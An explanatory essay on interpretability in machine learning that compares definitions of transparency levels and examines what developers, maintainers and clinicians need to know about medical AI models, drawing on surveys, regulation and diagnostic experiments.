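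Even a complete theory of training would not explain an individual output. A statistician may be able to prove that logistic regression has one best solution for the hospital's records, but she needs the fitted formula and the patient's details to explain why his risk came out at 25%. The proof would not give his daughter the reasons for sending him home, even if the law entitles her to them.

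## Whether one level of transparency implies another

If one level of transparency guaranteed the others, a hospital would only have to check for that one. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* nests the levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) also calls the levels hierarchical, but it lists simulatability first and says each level includes the one before, which, read literally, reverses the order.

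Lipton argued that developers who choose between a linear model and a deep neural network must often trade algorithmic transparency against decomposability. Linear models are trained in a well-understood way, but to match a network's accuracy, developers may have to give them heavily processed inputs, such as the slope of a patient's heart rate over six hours divided by its usual variation. A network can often use the raw readings, which any doctor would recognise. Lipton and two colleagues had encountered this problem when working with clinical measurements taken over time.

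Lipton described this as a trade-off between algorithmic transparency and decomposability. But decomposability requires more than meaningful inputs, and a large network meets none of the other requirements. The developers are instead choosing which parts of the model will be hard to interpret.

### Models that have some levels and lack others

The table applies Lipton's definitions to six cases. "Simulatable" here means that a person can work through the calculation in a reasonable time.

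| Model | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia formula, trained by logistic regression | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear model with 10,000 named inputs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Three-term formula with anonymised inputs, trained by logistic regression | Yes | No | Yes |
| Short list of rules found by a poorly understood search | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nearest-neighbour matching against 100,000 patients | No | Yes | Yes |
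| Large neural network | No | Inputs only | No |

The large linear model lacks only simulatability, the anonymised formula lacks only decomposability, and the rule list lacks only algorithmic transparency. So on these definitions, no level implies another, and even two levels together don't imply the third.

Each weight in the large linear model has a meaning, but that meaning depends on which other inputs the model contains, as with the weight on flu vaccination. Training has a single best set of weights only if the developers have enough varied records or penalize large weights.

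Users of the anonymised formula, like the clerk who had only the letters a, b and c, don't know what the inputs measure. Telling them would make the formula decomposable without changing any of its numbers.

A recent method for classifying DNA comes close to the rule list. An ordinary decision tree tests one position in the DNA at a time, so it has to grow very deep to recognise a pattern such as TATA, and may then only memorise its training examples. In *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (Huynh, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes several features of the sequence at each branch, with a reason and a description for each, and writes code to calculate them. The program scores the features by how well they separate the classes, and the language model uses the scores to revise them.

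Huynh and colleagues, citing Lipton, required their trees to be simulatable and decomposable but did not require algorithmic transparency. One feature the language model produced was the G content of positions 20 to 49, which a biologist can find by counting letters. But nobody can prove in advance which questions the model will propose for new data, and because it generates them partly at random, a second run may produce a different tree.

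Nearest-neighbour matching predicts a patient's outcome from the most similar patients on record. Training is easy to understand because it only stores the records, and the calculation has meaningful parts if the inputs and the measure of similarity are meaningful. But with ten inputs, comparing a new patient with 100,000 others takes about 2.9 million subtractions, squarings and additions. A person taking five seconds over each would need more than five months without a break. A doctor who sees the five closest matches can check whether they resemble her patient, but not whether any other records are closer.

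### Definitions that make the nesting true

The nesting works much better with the definitions in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. A model is simulatable only if a person can reason about it as a whole and its inputs have meanings that are easy to understand, so the anonymised formula doesn't qualify. Algorithmic transparency, in the survey's sense, concerns the path from input to output, so the rule list is algorithmically transparent regardless of how its developers found the rules.

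The survey then uses the levels as a scale of size and complexity. A small decision tree is simulatable, a larger one is only decomposable, and a very large one with complicated features is only algorithmically transparent. This scale reasonably describes how much help a person needs to follow a model, but it leaves out training.

The survey applies the scale inconsistently. It rates support vector machines as meeting none of the three levels, but the simplest kind multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, as the pneumonia formula does. With three named inputs, it would be just as easy to follow.

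Even the more generous version has exceptions. The 25-parameter network that Slack and colleagues printed on a worksheet does little more than check whether one input is negative. Someone who notices this can reason about the whole network, although most of its weights still mean nothing to her. One could reply that she understands a simpler rule with the same outputs and not the network itself, but that would make the nesting true by definition, because understanding the whole model would already include understanding its parts.

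Lipton's wording could support the claim that a simulatable model must also be decomposable, if "contemplating" a whole model includes knowing what its parts stand for. Algorithmic transparency still doesn't follow, because studying a finished model, however closely, can't show for certain what training will produce next time.

### When understanding the parts is enough

People can also fail to understand a small model even when each of its parts has a meaning. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) therefore proposes a criterion that requires a valid explanation of every part and of every way the parts combine. It presents meeting the criterion as sufficient for a model to be explainable, but not as necessary.

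Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2024), in *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*, proposed two rules for building formulas that stay understandable as they grow. Developers may apply a function of one variable, which a reader can plot, to any expression that is already understandable. They may also add, subtract, multiply or divide two understandable expressions that have no inputs in common.

Shared inputs can mislead a reader who studies each part of a formula separately. If x lies between 0 and 1, so does 1 − x. The product of two unrelated quantities in that range could be anything from 0 to 1, but x(1 − x) is never more than 0.25. The pneumonia formula avoids this problem because each input appears only once. The rules are less restrictive than they look, since 86 of the 100 physics equations in a standard collection can be written in a form that obeys them.

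### How a 2026 benchmark sorts its methods

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tests 16 interpretable methods and labels each with its main kind of transparency. It labels decision trees and symbolic regression simulatable; linear regression, logistic regression and additive models decomposable; and nearest-neighbour matching and naive Bayes algorithmically transparent. Naive Bayes counts how often each input value occurs with each outcome and combines the resulting probabilities as if the inputs were independent.

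Labelling each method with a single level of transparency can hide the other levels it has. The pneumonia formula, a logistic regression, has all three. Naive Bayes is also decomposable because, according to the benchmark, people can assess what each input contributes. The benchmark defines algorithmic transparency as a fully open mathematical process from input to output. All the methods it tests have this property, so the label does not distinguish naive Bayes and nearest-neighbour matching from the rest.

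Whether a label fits a model can depend on the model's settings. The benchmark limits decision trees to six levels of questions, so a tree has at most 64 end points and the label "simulatable" is reasonable. But it calls polynomial regression decomposable while acknowledging that the model's many terms reduce transparency. With 20 inputs, a polynomial of degree three can have 1,770 terms besides the constant. One of them might be age squared times heart rate, which is hard to interpret by itself. The training method sets many of the weights to zero, but the remaining terms may still be hard to read.

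The label for symbolic regression is the most doubtful. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar used the same software as the benchmark to find a formula for the stress in a piece of aluminium at 300°C as it stretches. A formula with 4 terms explained only 16% of the variation. One with 18 terms explained 97%:

stress = 168 × cos((7.23 − cos(e^(−421x))) × (x − 2.03)) − 88.1

Here x is how far the metal has stretched relative to its original length. Anyone with a scientific calculator can work out the stress for a given x, but few people could tell from the formula that the stress rises almost at once from about 0 to 80 and then falls. A plot would show this immediately. The benchmark allowed formulas of up to 70 terms, although its selection rule penalised complexity and usually chose short ones.

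The labels are also of little use to a maintainer who wants to know how a model was trained. The simulatable label covers both symbolic regression and a tree method that searches for a provably optimal tree. Symbolic regression tries out and modifies many candidate formulas, and in the benchmark this search was stopped after 300 seconds without any guarantee that it had found the best one.

### Creel's three forms of transparency

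In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel divided transparency differently, into functional transparency (knowing the algorithm), structural transparency (knowing how the code carries it out) and run transparency (knowing what happened in a particular run). Creel argued that each form can occur without the others.

A system can be transparent at one level but not at another. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages were supposed to calculate, but discovered errors in the code only when they compared the packages' results. Physicists who send telescopes up on balloons can understand both their algorithm and their code and still get corrupted data, because cosmic rays change bits in the equipment.

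Creel's forms of transparency partly overlap with Lipton's levels. Structural transparency includes much of what Lipton meant by decomposability, but it also requires knowing how the parts work together. Creel added this requirement because someone might trace one easy path through a program, such as an input that immediately causes an error message, and learn almost nothing about the rest. Functional transparency covers both the trained model and the procedure that trained it. Lipton's scheme separates the two, which is better for a maintainer because she may understand one and not the other. Creel recognised the difference and encouraged others to subdivide functional transparency where this helps.

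Run transparency, which is not one of Lipton's levels, can matter a great deal in practice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes how faults in the company's infrastructure made its Claude models give worse answers. One fault sent requests to the wrong servers and, in the worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Another fault came from a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. The fault sometimes excluded the most probable next word when a model was generating text. Whether this happened depended on how many requests the chips were processing together, which operations ran before or after, and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

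Someone able to work through all of the model's weights by hand would have found the answer the model should have given, which was not necessarily the answer the user received. Understanding the training procedure would not have revealed the fault either. To find it, Anthropic's engineers had to investigate the servers, the compiler and the arithmetic on the chips.

### What the levels leave out

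People can know how a model works without knowing how its data were collected. Creel gave the example of scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, which often use the number of earlier arrests. If the police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same conduct, the scores will reflect this. Even if a court published a score so simple that every defendant could calculate it, they could not learn from the formula how the police had made the arrests.

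The levels also don't cover why an organisation uses a system. *Complying with the EU AI Act* (2025) presents them alongside a scheme by Walmsley, under which organisations should explain why they use a system, state what it can and cannot do, and tell people when they are dealing with AI. An organisation can disclose all of this about a network even if nobody understands how the network works.

Transparency at any level also does not imply good performance. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, distinguished doubts about how well a model has been checked against the world from doubts about its inferences, and argued that the standard for both should rise with the harm a mistake could do. The pneumonia formula has all three levels of transparency, but its numbers are invented, so using it on patients would be reckless.

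The levels also don't cover what people do with an output. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2016) questions whether seeing inside a system is enough to understand or govern it. Suppose the hospital admits pneumonia patients whose predicted risk is above 20%. The confused 70-year-old, at 25%, is admitted. If managers raise the threshold to 30% when beds are short in winter, the hospital will send him home, even though the formula, the meaning of its parts and the way the developers trained it have not changed.

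## How needs differ by role, and what developers and maintainers need

A nurse, an engineer and an accident investigator may use the same risk score for different purposes, so they need to know different things about the system that produced it. To find out what a person needs, one can identify their task, the question they must answer to do it, and the lowest level of transparency that would let them answer it.

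A clerk who checks the hospital computer's arithmetic needs only simulatability. A developer who wants to know whether a network relies on the ward code may need none of the three levels, because she can change the ward code and see whether the output changes.

Asking for the least transparency that lets a person answer her question avoids giving her information that gets in her way. In the apartment experiments, people shown a formula with eight weights were worse at predicting its outputs than people who weren't shown it. Publishing details can also expose private records or help an attacker. The levels of transparency can't be ranked to find the least a person needs, because no level implies another.

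### Lists of roles

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles. Creators build a system, operators enter inputs and receive outputs, and executors make decisions based on those outputs. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, data-subjects are the people whose records trained the model, and examiners audit or investigate the system. One person can have several roles. A doctor who uses a diagnostic system is both operator and executor, and the researchers debated whether the patient is also an executor, since the patient ultimately chooses the treatment.

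They concluded that creators need both explanations of outputs and information about the system's inner workings and training data, and that executors mainly need explanations. Data-subjects usually don't see any output, so only information about the system itself is useful to them.

Zednik matched these roles to questions. Operators, such as the bank teller, ask what a system does. Executors, examiners, data-subjects and decision-subjects ask why it does this, by which Zednik meant how its behaviour relates to the world. A loan officer has to know that an output of 0.794 means a high financial risk, and an examiner has to know whether the model associates foreign birth with risk. Neither necessarily has to look inside the model, since the examiner, for example, could submit pairs of applications that differ only in place of birth. Engineers have to look inside to change how the system works.

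Preece, Harborne and colleagues, who drew up the six roles, also proposed a simpler division in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), based on software engineering's distinction between verification, or "building the system right", and validation, or "building the right system". They suggested that developers and theorists care more about verification and therefore want transparency, while users and people concerned with ethics care more about validation and get more from post-hoc explanations.

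They acknowledged that this might be an overgeneralisation, and the asthma case suggests that it is. The pneumonia model was "built right", in that it had learned its records correctly, but it was the wrong model for deciding which patients to admit. That is a failure of validation, yet researchers found it by reading the model's rules.

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises lists of roles for confusing what people know with what they need. An auditor who knows less about machine learning than a developer may still want to examine individual features, as the developer does. The paper also objects that these lists treat roles as fairly static. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, found that practitioners' tasks and strategies changed as a project moved from planning through building to deployment.

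Both points are reasons to start from the task. Zednik and Tomsett and colleagues also counted maintenance as part of a creator's work, but the person who maintains a system in a hospital may never have met its developers or seen its weights.

### A standard with a scale for each group

A draft standard from the engineering association IEEE gives each group its own scale of transparency, from 0 (none) to 5 (the highest level achievable). Winfield, Booth and colleagues, who helped to write the draft, illustrated it in *IEEE P7001* (2021) with an imaginary company that designs a cleaning robot for hospitals. The table summarises the scales and the levels chosen for the robot.

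| Group | Lower levels | Higher levels | Cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | A manual or an interactive guide | Answers to "why did you just do that?" and "what would you do if …?" | 1 and 2 |
| General public | The machine makes clear that it is one | Information about the data it collects | 1 and 2 |
| Safety certifiers | Evidence of how the designers tested it | A simulation, the source code, details of training data | 3 |
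| Accident investigators | Recordings of the surroundings and a log of inputs, commands and outputs | A log of decisions and the reasons for them, with tools to display it | 3 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Certified quality management and an ethical risk assessment | Ethical governance and complete audit trails | 4 |

The scales are independent, so a robot that keeps an excellent log for investigators may still have a useless manual. The company also had to justify not choosing higher levels. For example, it decided that users did not need to be able to ask the robot why it had done something, because the robot had few behaviours and signalled them with lights and sounds.

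A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so readers learn very little from the word "compliant" without the system's levels. Winfield and colleagues warned against using the word alone.

The scales also mostly measure disclosure. One problem the drafters discussed was whether a system is transparent if people can inspect every part but can't understand the resulting behaviour.

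In 2021, robots that could answer "why" and "what if" questions were beyond the state of the art. Language models now answer such questions fluently, but the draft requires information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour, so a plausible explanation that does not reflect those causes would not qualify.

### What users say they want to know

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to supply instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, tested accuracy and foreseeable risks, how people can oversee it, and what maintenance it needs. They must also cover its data and its performance for particular groups where appropriate, and how to collect and read its logs where relevant.

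Most of this is disclosure, which requires none of Lipton's three levels. But Article 13 also requires a system's operation to be transparent enough for deployers, those who use it, "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". How much transparency they need depends on what they have to do.

Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in healthcare AI*, tested whether the instructions for medical AI devices match what people want to know. They surveyed 812 people in the European Economic Area online: 238 managers, 115 health professionals, 229 patients with chronic illnesses and 230 IT workers. The survey covered 24 questions someone might have about such a device, adapted from a review of 105 earlier studies. Each participant saw two questions, rated how relevant the information was to using the device with trust, and chose which of twelve sections of the instructions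 would probably contain the answer.

On average, people rated all 24 questions clearly above 3, the neutral point on a five-point scale. Data protection was rated highest, at 4.72, and advertising on the device lowest, at 3.52. The table shows how each group ranked six of the questions, with its average rating in brackets. Rank 1 is the highest, although the caption in the published paper wrongly gives it as the lowest.

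| Question | Managers | Health professionals | Patients | IT workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the device protect personal data? | 1 (4.86) | 3 (4.80) | 1 (4.58) | 2 (4.71) |
| Which types of patient did testing underrepresent? | 10 (4.25) | 2 (4.85) | 3 (4.40) | 16 (4.00) |
| Did anyone test that it works as expected? | 5 (4.56) | 15 (4.25) | 2 (4.47) | 6 (4.38) |
| Does it explain its results simply? | 8 (4.36) | 14 (4.30) | 4 (4.36) | 4 (4.43) |
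| Is training available? | 21 (3.78) | 7 (4.55) | 16 (3.95) | 21 (3.86) |
| Which regulations must it follow? | 9 (4.26) | 23 (3.62) | 13 (4.00) | 17 (3.93) |

Some of these differences make sense. A doctor has to decide whether a result applies to her patient, so gaps in testing matter to her. But the ranks exaggerate the differences between the groups. The four average ratings for simple explanations differ by only 0.13, yet their ranks range from 4 to 14.

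The samples were also small. Each person saw only two questions, so about ten health professionals and nineteen IT workers rated each one. If one of ten health professionals had given the group's fourth-ranked question a 3 instead of a 5, its average would have fallen by 0.2, enough to move it down to about eleventh. The survey is better evidence that all the groups want this kind of information than of exactly how their priorities differ.

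People often disagreed about which section to look in. For 14 of the 24 questions, no section got half of the choices, and for the question of whether the device connects to the regional healthcare system, the most popular section got only 18%. For cybersecurity and human oversight, however, 71% chose the same section. Spagnolli and colleagues recommended adding a layer of navigation based on users' questions and putting the information that matters most to each group first.

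The questions were generic, and nobody tested whether participants understood the instructions. The researchers did not require managers or IT workers to have jobs in hospitals, and they did not survey patients' families. None of the 24 questions covered what happens when someone retrains or updates the device, so the answers reveal little about what a maintainer needs.

Article 13 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The law firm Cooley lists medical devices in the second group. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

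The rules for hospitals may change again before then. A Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the EU's medical device rules the primary framework for such products, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*, in the German journal Pharmazeutische Zeitung, reports that the European Parliament's health committee has since adopted its position on the reform.

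### What developers need to find and fix faults

A developer debugging a model needs to know where an error comes from and what to change. Testing can show that the model is wrong about certain patients, but it often can't show why. Decomposability helps because she can look for a part that does something unexpected.

Caruana and colleagues found the odd coding of heart rates in this way. An accuracy test on patients from the same records would probably have missed it, because their heart rates had the same coding.

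Repairs can also be easier to check when the parts of a model have a meaning. A developer who changes the asthma weight in a logistic regression can read the new number, but after retraining a neural network she has no single number to inspect.

How much of a model a developer needs to understand depends on whether she already knows about the error. To fix a known error, she only needs to understand the parts that cause it, and an experiment on the inputs may be enough. To search for errors that nobody has noticed, she would ideally understand every part, which nobody can yet do for a large neural network.

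Access to every step of a system's reasoning helps only if the reader can understand the steps. Preece and colleagues recalled that the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which reasoned with explicit symbols and rules, could print a trace of everything they had done. Developers often found these traces hard to interpret, and end-users could barely follow them.

When developers can't read a model's parts, they can use post-hoc tools such as heatmaps, which are saliency maps for any kind of input. Zednik noted that if a loan system gives an absurdly high risk, the cause is more likely to be an influential input, such as a date of birth in the wrong format, than a misspelled surname that hardly affects the result. A heatmap can also show that the edges of pictures don't affect a network's output, so a developer could crop them to save memory. But a heatmap shows only what to change in the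 model's behaviour. To work out how to change it, a developer usually needs to know something about the calculations between input and output.

Algorithmic transparency can help a developer narrow down the cause of a fault. If a logistic regression has converged to its single best solution and still has a strange weight, she can rule out the starting point and examine the data and the choice of inputs. With a neural network, she may have to train several copies with different random seeds to tell whether the fault comes from the data or from chance.

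Many developers now build on models that another company trained and depend on that company for information. Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, interviewed 71 people at ten private organisations who develop or use large language models. Asked about transparency and explainability, 53% mentioned decisions about the model's design and 47% mentioned the reasons behind an output. Developers, researchers and quality assessors wanted technical details so they could choose which model to adapt, debug the whole system or identify possible harms.

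These early results concern what people said they needed, and Balayn and colleagues cautioned against basing obligations on that alone. Participants left out many kinds of information that earlier research had identified. One participant thought that making a system transparent would necessarily make it fair.

### What maintainers need to keep a system working

A maintainer has to notice when a system gets worse, find out why, and change it without causing new problems. Only some of this work requires understanding the model or its training.

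| Task | Question | Least that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a decline | Do outcomes still match predictions? | Records of predictions and outcomes |
| Find the cause | Did the inputs, the model or other software change? | Logs of meaningful inputs, and version records |
| Retrain the model | What will training produce from the new data? | Algorithmic transparency |
| Approve a new version | Which cases does it treat differently? | Tests of both versions on the same cases |
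| Delete someone's data | Does the model still depend on it? | Knowledge of whether the model stores cases or has to be retrained |

An invented case shows why the distinction matters. Suppose 400 patients with pneumonia arrive one winter, all aged 70 and none of them confused, and 100 have low blood pressure. The pneumonia formula gives a 33% risk of death with low blood pressure and 13% without it, so it should predict about 33 + 39 = 72 deaths. But an update to the records software has stopped blood pressure from reaching the model, and the computer enters 0, meaning no low blood pressure, for everyone. The formula therefore predicts 52 deaths.

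If 72 patients die, 20 more than predicted, the maintainer can see from the predictions and outcomes alone that something is probably wrong. The excess is about three standard deviations, which chance would rarely produce. She can look for the cause without knowing any of the formula's weights, because the logs show that the share of patients with low blood pressure drops from a quarter to zero on the day of the update.

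She might instead assume that pneumonia had become more dangerous and retrain the model on that winter's records. Anyone who understands logistic regression can foresee that the retrained model would give all 400 patients a risk of 18%, because logistic regression in its basic form makes the predicted deaths in the training records add up to the actual number. The total would be right again and the warning sign would disappear, but the model would no longer distinguish patients with a 33% risk from those with a 13% risk.

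The inputs can also change because the world has changed, for example when a hospital treats a different mix of patients or buys new cameras. Engineers call this drift. A maintainer who knows about such a change in advance can run the kind of stress test D'Amour and Heller recommended.

A maintainer who retrains a neural network has no proof of what the training will produce, so she usually relies on regression tests ("regression" here means a step backwards and is unrelated to logistic regression). She runs the old and new versions on a fixed set of cases and looks at the ones where their answers differ.

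Comparing overall scores isn't enough, because two versions with the same score can make different mistakes. If each version answers 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases correctly, they could disagree on as many as 200 cases, which happens when they have no mistakes in common. Doctors who had learned when to distrust the old version would then face 100 new errors.

Tests can also miss rare errors. If a new version makes no dangerous mistakes in 300 randomly chosen cases, it could still make them in 1% of cases overall, because a version with that error rate would pass the test about 5% of the time. A group that makes up 2% of patients would contribute only about six of the 300 cases, so the maintainer should test important groups separately.

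Maintainers also need a record of which version produced each output, and a copy of the previous version in case they have to restore it. The record should cover more than the model's weights, because some faults arise in servers or compilers, as did those that made Claude's answers worse in 2025.

If a former patient asks the hospital to delete her records, the maintainer has to know what kind of model the hospital uses to say whether the deletion will affect future predictions. Tomsett and colleagues pointed out that a nearest-neighbour model changes as soon as someone deletes a stored case, while a neural network keeps the same weights until someone retrains it.

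The interviews by Balayn and colleagues don't make clear how many practitioners use such records. Only 4% of participants, all in customer-facing roles, mentioned logs of inputs and outputs, and 9% mentioned being able to trace errors. But developers discussed some kinds of information when describing their work and not when asked about transparency, so engineers may use logs every day without thinking of them as a form of transparency.

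A maintainer at a hospital often can't retrain the model, because the company that sold it handles retraining. The company's engineers need to understand the training procedure or test its results thoroughly. The hospital's maintainer needs to know when a new version is coming and what has changed, and needs a chance to test it on local patients first.

Article 13 will give her some of this. The instructions must describe necessary maintenance, including software updates, and any changes the provider had already planned when the system was first assessed. The second requirement does not cover changes the provider decides on later, so a hospital would be wise to have its contract require notice of every update.

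## What clinicians need in order to use a model's output

A clinician has to decide whether to act on one output for one patient. Suppose the hospital's computer shows a 25% risk of death for the confused 70-year-old with pneumonia, and his doctor must either admit him or send him home. She can't change the model, but she can examine him and knows things about him that aren't among the model's inputs.

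### Questions about a single output

Before relying on the figure, the doctor needs to know whether anyone has tested the model on patients like this one. She can learn this from test results for his age group at a hospital like hers. Developers can disclose these results as easily for a neural network as for a formula, so the model doesn't need to meet any of Lipton's three levels of transparency.

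The doctor also needs to know how far to trust a predicted risk. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that about a quarter of the patients with a 25% risk die. The hospital can check this from its records of predictions and outcomes, but calibration is an average over many patients. The invented pneumonia formula also gives 25% for a 30-year-old with both confusion and low blood pressure, because −4 + 0.9 + 1.2 + 0.8 = −1.1. If the training records contained thousands of 70-year-olds but only three patients like this 30-year-old, the doctor should trust the 25% for the younger patient less. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) recommends that developers measure this kind of uncertainty and decide in advance when a system should leave the judgement to a person.

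To know what information the model used, a clinician needs a list of its inputs with clear definitions, which is one part of decomposability. The output needs a clear definition too. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, call this semantic transparency and consider it essential. Their example is acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can be mild or fatal. A review of models that predict it found 44 different definitions of the condition. Even models that used the same definition could differ in whether "patient weight" meant a measured, estimated or ideal weight. A doctor can't know how to respond to a kidney injury warning unless she knows which definition the developers used.

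She may also want to know how much each input counted. Suppose the man's daughter says he has been confused for years because of dementia. In the formula, confusion adds 0.8 to the log-odds, and without it his risk would be 13%. With a black box, the doctor could get the equivalent figure by changing the entry for confusion and running the model again. She can't learn from either method which figure suits a man with dementia, because that depends on why the patients in the training records were confused.

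Finally, she has to consider what the model leaves out. She can see from the list of inputs alone that the formula omits asthma, for example, but she needs medical knowledge to judge how much asthma matters. Working through the whole calculation would only let her check the computer's arithmetic, which the hospital can do once for all its doctors. She doesn't need to know how training would turn out on other data.

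### What clinicians ask for

Tonekaboni and colleagues (2019) found that clinicians wanted to know which variables had led to a model's decision. Bakumenko and colleagues report that one intensive-care clinician "would want to know the equation to know what the weights are", which is a request for decomposability. Intensive-care clinicians also wanted to see which changes in a patient's condition had produced a prediction. Clinicians regarded a certainty score as a kind of explanation, although it does not show how the model works.

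Gynaecologists in a later study cared less about a model's workings. In *Meaningful Transparency for Clinicians*, Schor, Kallina and colleagues (2024) worked with 15 gynaecologists in the UK and the Netherlands, using the example of a neural network that outlines ovarian cancer on CT scans. In a workshop, ten of them sorted 28 published recommendations for explainable AI into their own categories, then arranged the categories by how relevant the information was and when they would need it. They placed the reasons for using the tool at all as the most relevant information, above how the model works, and as what they would need first. The participants also added a category missing from the recommendations, for evidence of the tool's benefits, side effects and patient outcomes.

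Six gynaecologists, one of whom had attended the workshop, gave individual interviews. They imagined typical colleagues, some quick and intuitive and others slow and analytical, and for each one they again put the reasons for using the tool first. They wanted most of this information before the hospital introduced the tool. One imagined an interface that would show less background information each time he used it, until only a small question mark remained.

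The two studies may differ partly because of the models involved. A risk score can come from an equation that a doctor could read, but a network that analyses scans has no equation short enough to read. Schor and colleagues also had few participants, who were mostly interested in AI but had little experience of it. Some described AI systems as "magic". The hospital survey by Spagnolli and colleagues gives similar evidence, since health professionals ranked gaps in testing second among 24 topics. But all of this evidence concerns what clinicians expect to find useful, and they could be wrong about what would improve their decisions.

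### Whether explanations improve diagnosis

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, each of them read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see the model's predictions with explanations, in the form of heatmaps of the chest X-ray, and 231 to see the predictions alone.

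*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, written by Malcom and Smith for the researchers' university, reports that clinicians made the right diagnosis about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with heatmaps. The researchers also deliberately trained some models to be biased, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, to about 62%, and heatmaps did not make up the loss, even when they highlighted something irrelevant such as low bone density.

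A clinician could have detected the bias from such a heatmap only by realising that the highlighted bones indicated old age and that the model was treating age as evidence of pneumonia. This is hard to infer from one heatmap, especially as an 85-year-old with breathing trouble may well have pneumonia. A developer who compared heatmaps from several hundred patients would be much more likely to notice the pattern. The experiment therefore counts against relying on clinicians to catch a biased model during their ordinary work, but it doesn't show that heatmaps are useless to everyone.

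The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller study in which heatmaps also added little. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, then with a saliency heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap. The second gain is about seven more correct readings out of 875, which could easily be chance.

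Explanations in words did better in an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, which was already an old model when the study appeared. The table compares the three groups that received advice.

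| Advice from GPT-4 | GPT-4's first diagnosis correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, with a short reason for each | 65% | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

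Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning also beat those who saw a single diagnosis by 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues concluded that the reasoning had helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The last column of the table doesn't clearly support this. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists with step-by-step reasoning adopted its diagnosis about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. But they accepted its correct diagnoses more often, 91–94% of the time compared with 81–90%. The reasoning may therefore have helped mainly by making radiologists more likely to accept correct diagnoses.

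Some of the benefit also came from better advice, because GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this, but it had no significant benefit in the cases where all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong. In those cases, radiologists were right 94% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 96% with the list of five. With only 23 to 30 radiologists in each group, the experiment was too small to show how much the explanation itself contributed.

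Reviews of such experiments find mixed results. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* compared four commonly studied factors: clinicians' expertise, their attitude to AI, whether the AI gave an explanation and whether its advice was correct. Attitude and correctness had the most consistent effects. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones, but it also links reassuring explanations to excessive reliance. Some positive results don't show whether explanations help clinicians catch errors, because the experiments included none. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, all the advice was correct, so an explanation that only increased trust would have looked like a success.

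### A warning about explaining single predictions

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam warned that clinicians could not rely on existing methods to explain individual predictions. A heatmap may show that part of a lung influenced a prediction without showing what the model found there, and doctors tend to assume it found what they would have looked for. The three researchers recommended thorough testing as a better safeguard and considered explanations more useful for checking a model's behaviour over many cases.

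Jabbour and colleagues' results fit this warning well. A more recent review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, similarly argues that most explanation methods make systems seem more interpretable than they are. It recommends telling clinicians about a system's purpose, limits, uncertainty and supporting evidence so they can decide whether to trust, check or reject an output.

*AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* argues that clinicians don't need to follow each computational step, but do need explanations that fit accepted medical reasoning. It proposes holding AI to the standard people expect of human reasoning. On this view, doctors need a justification, meaning reasons that would make the diagnosis right, whether or not those reasons caused the model to give it.

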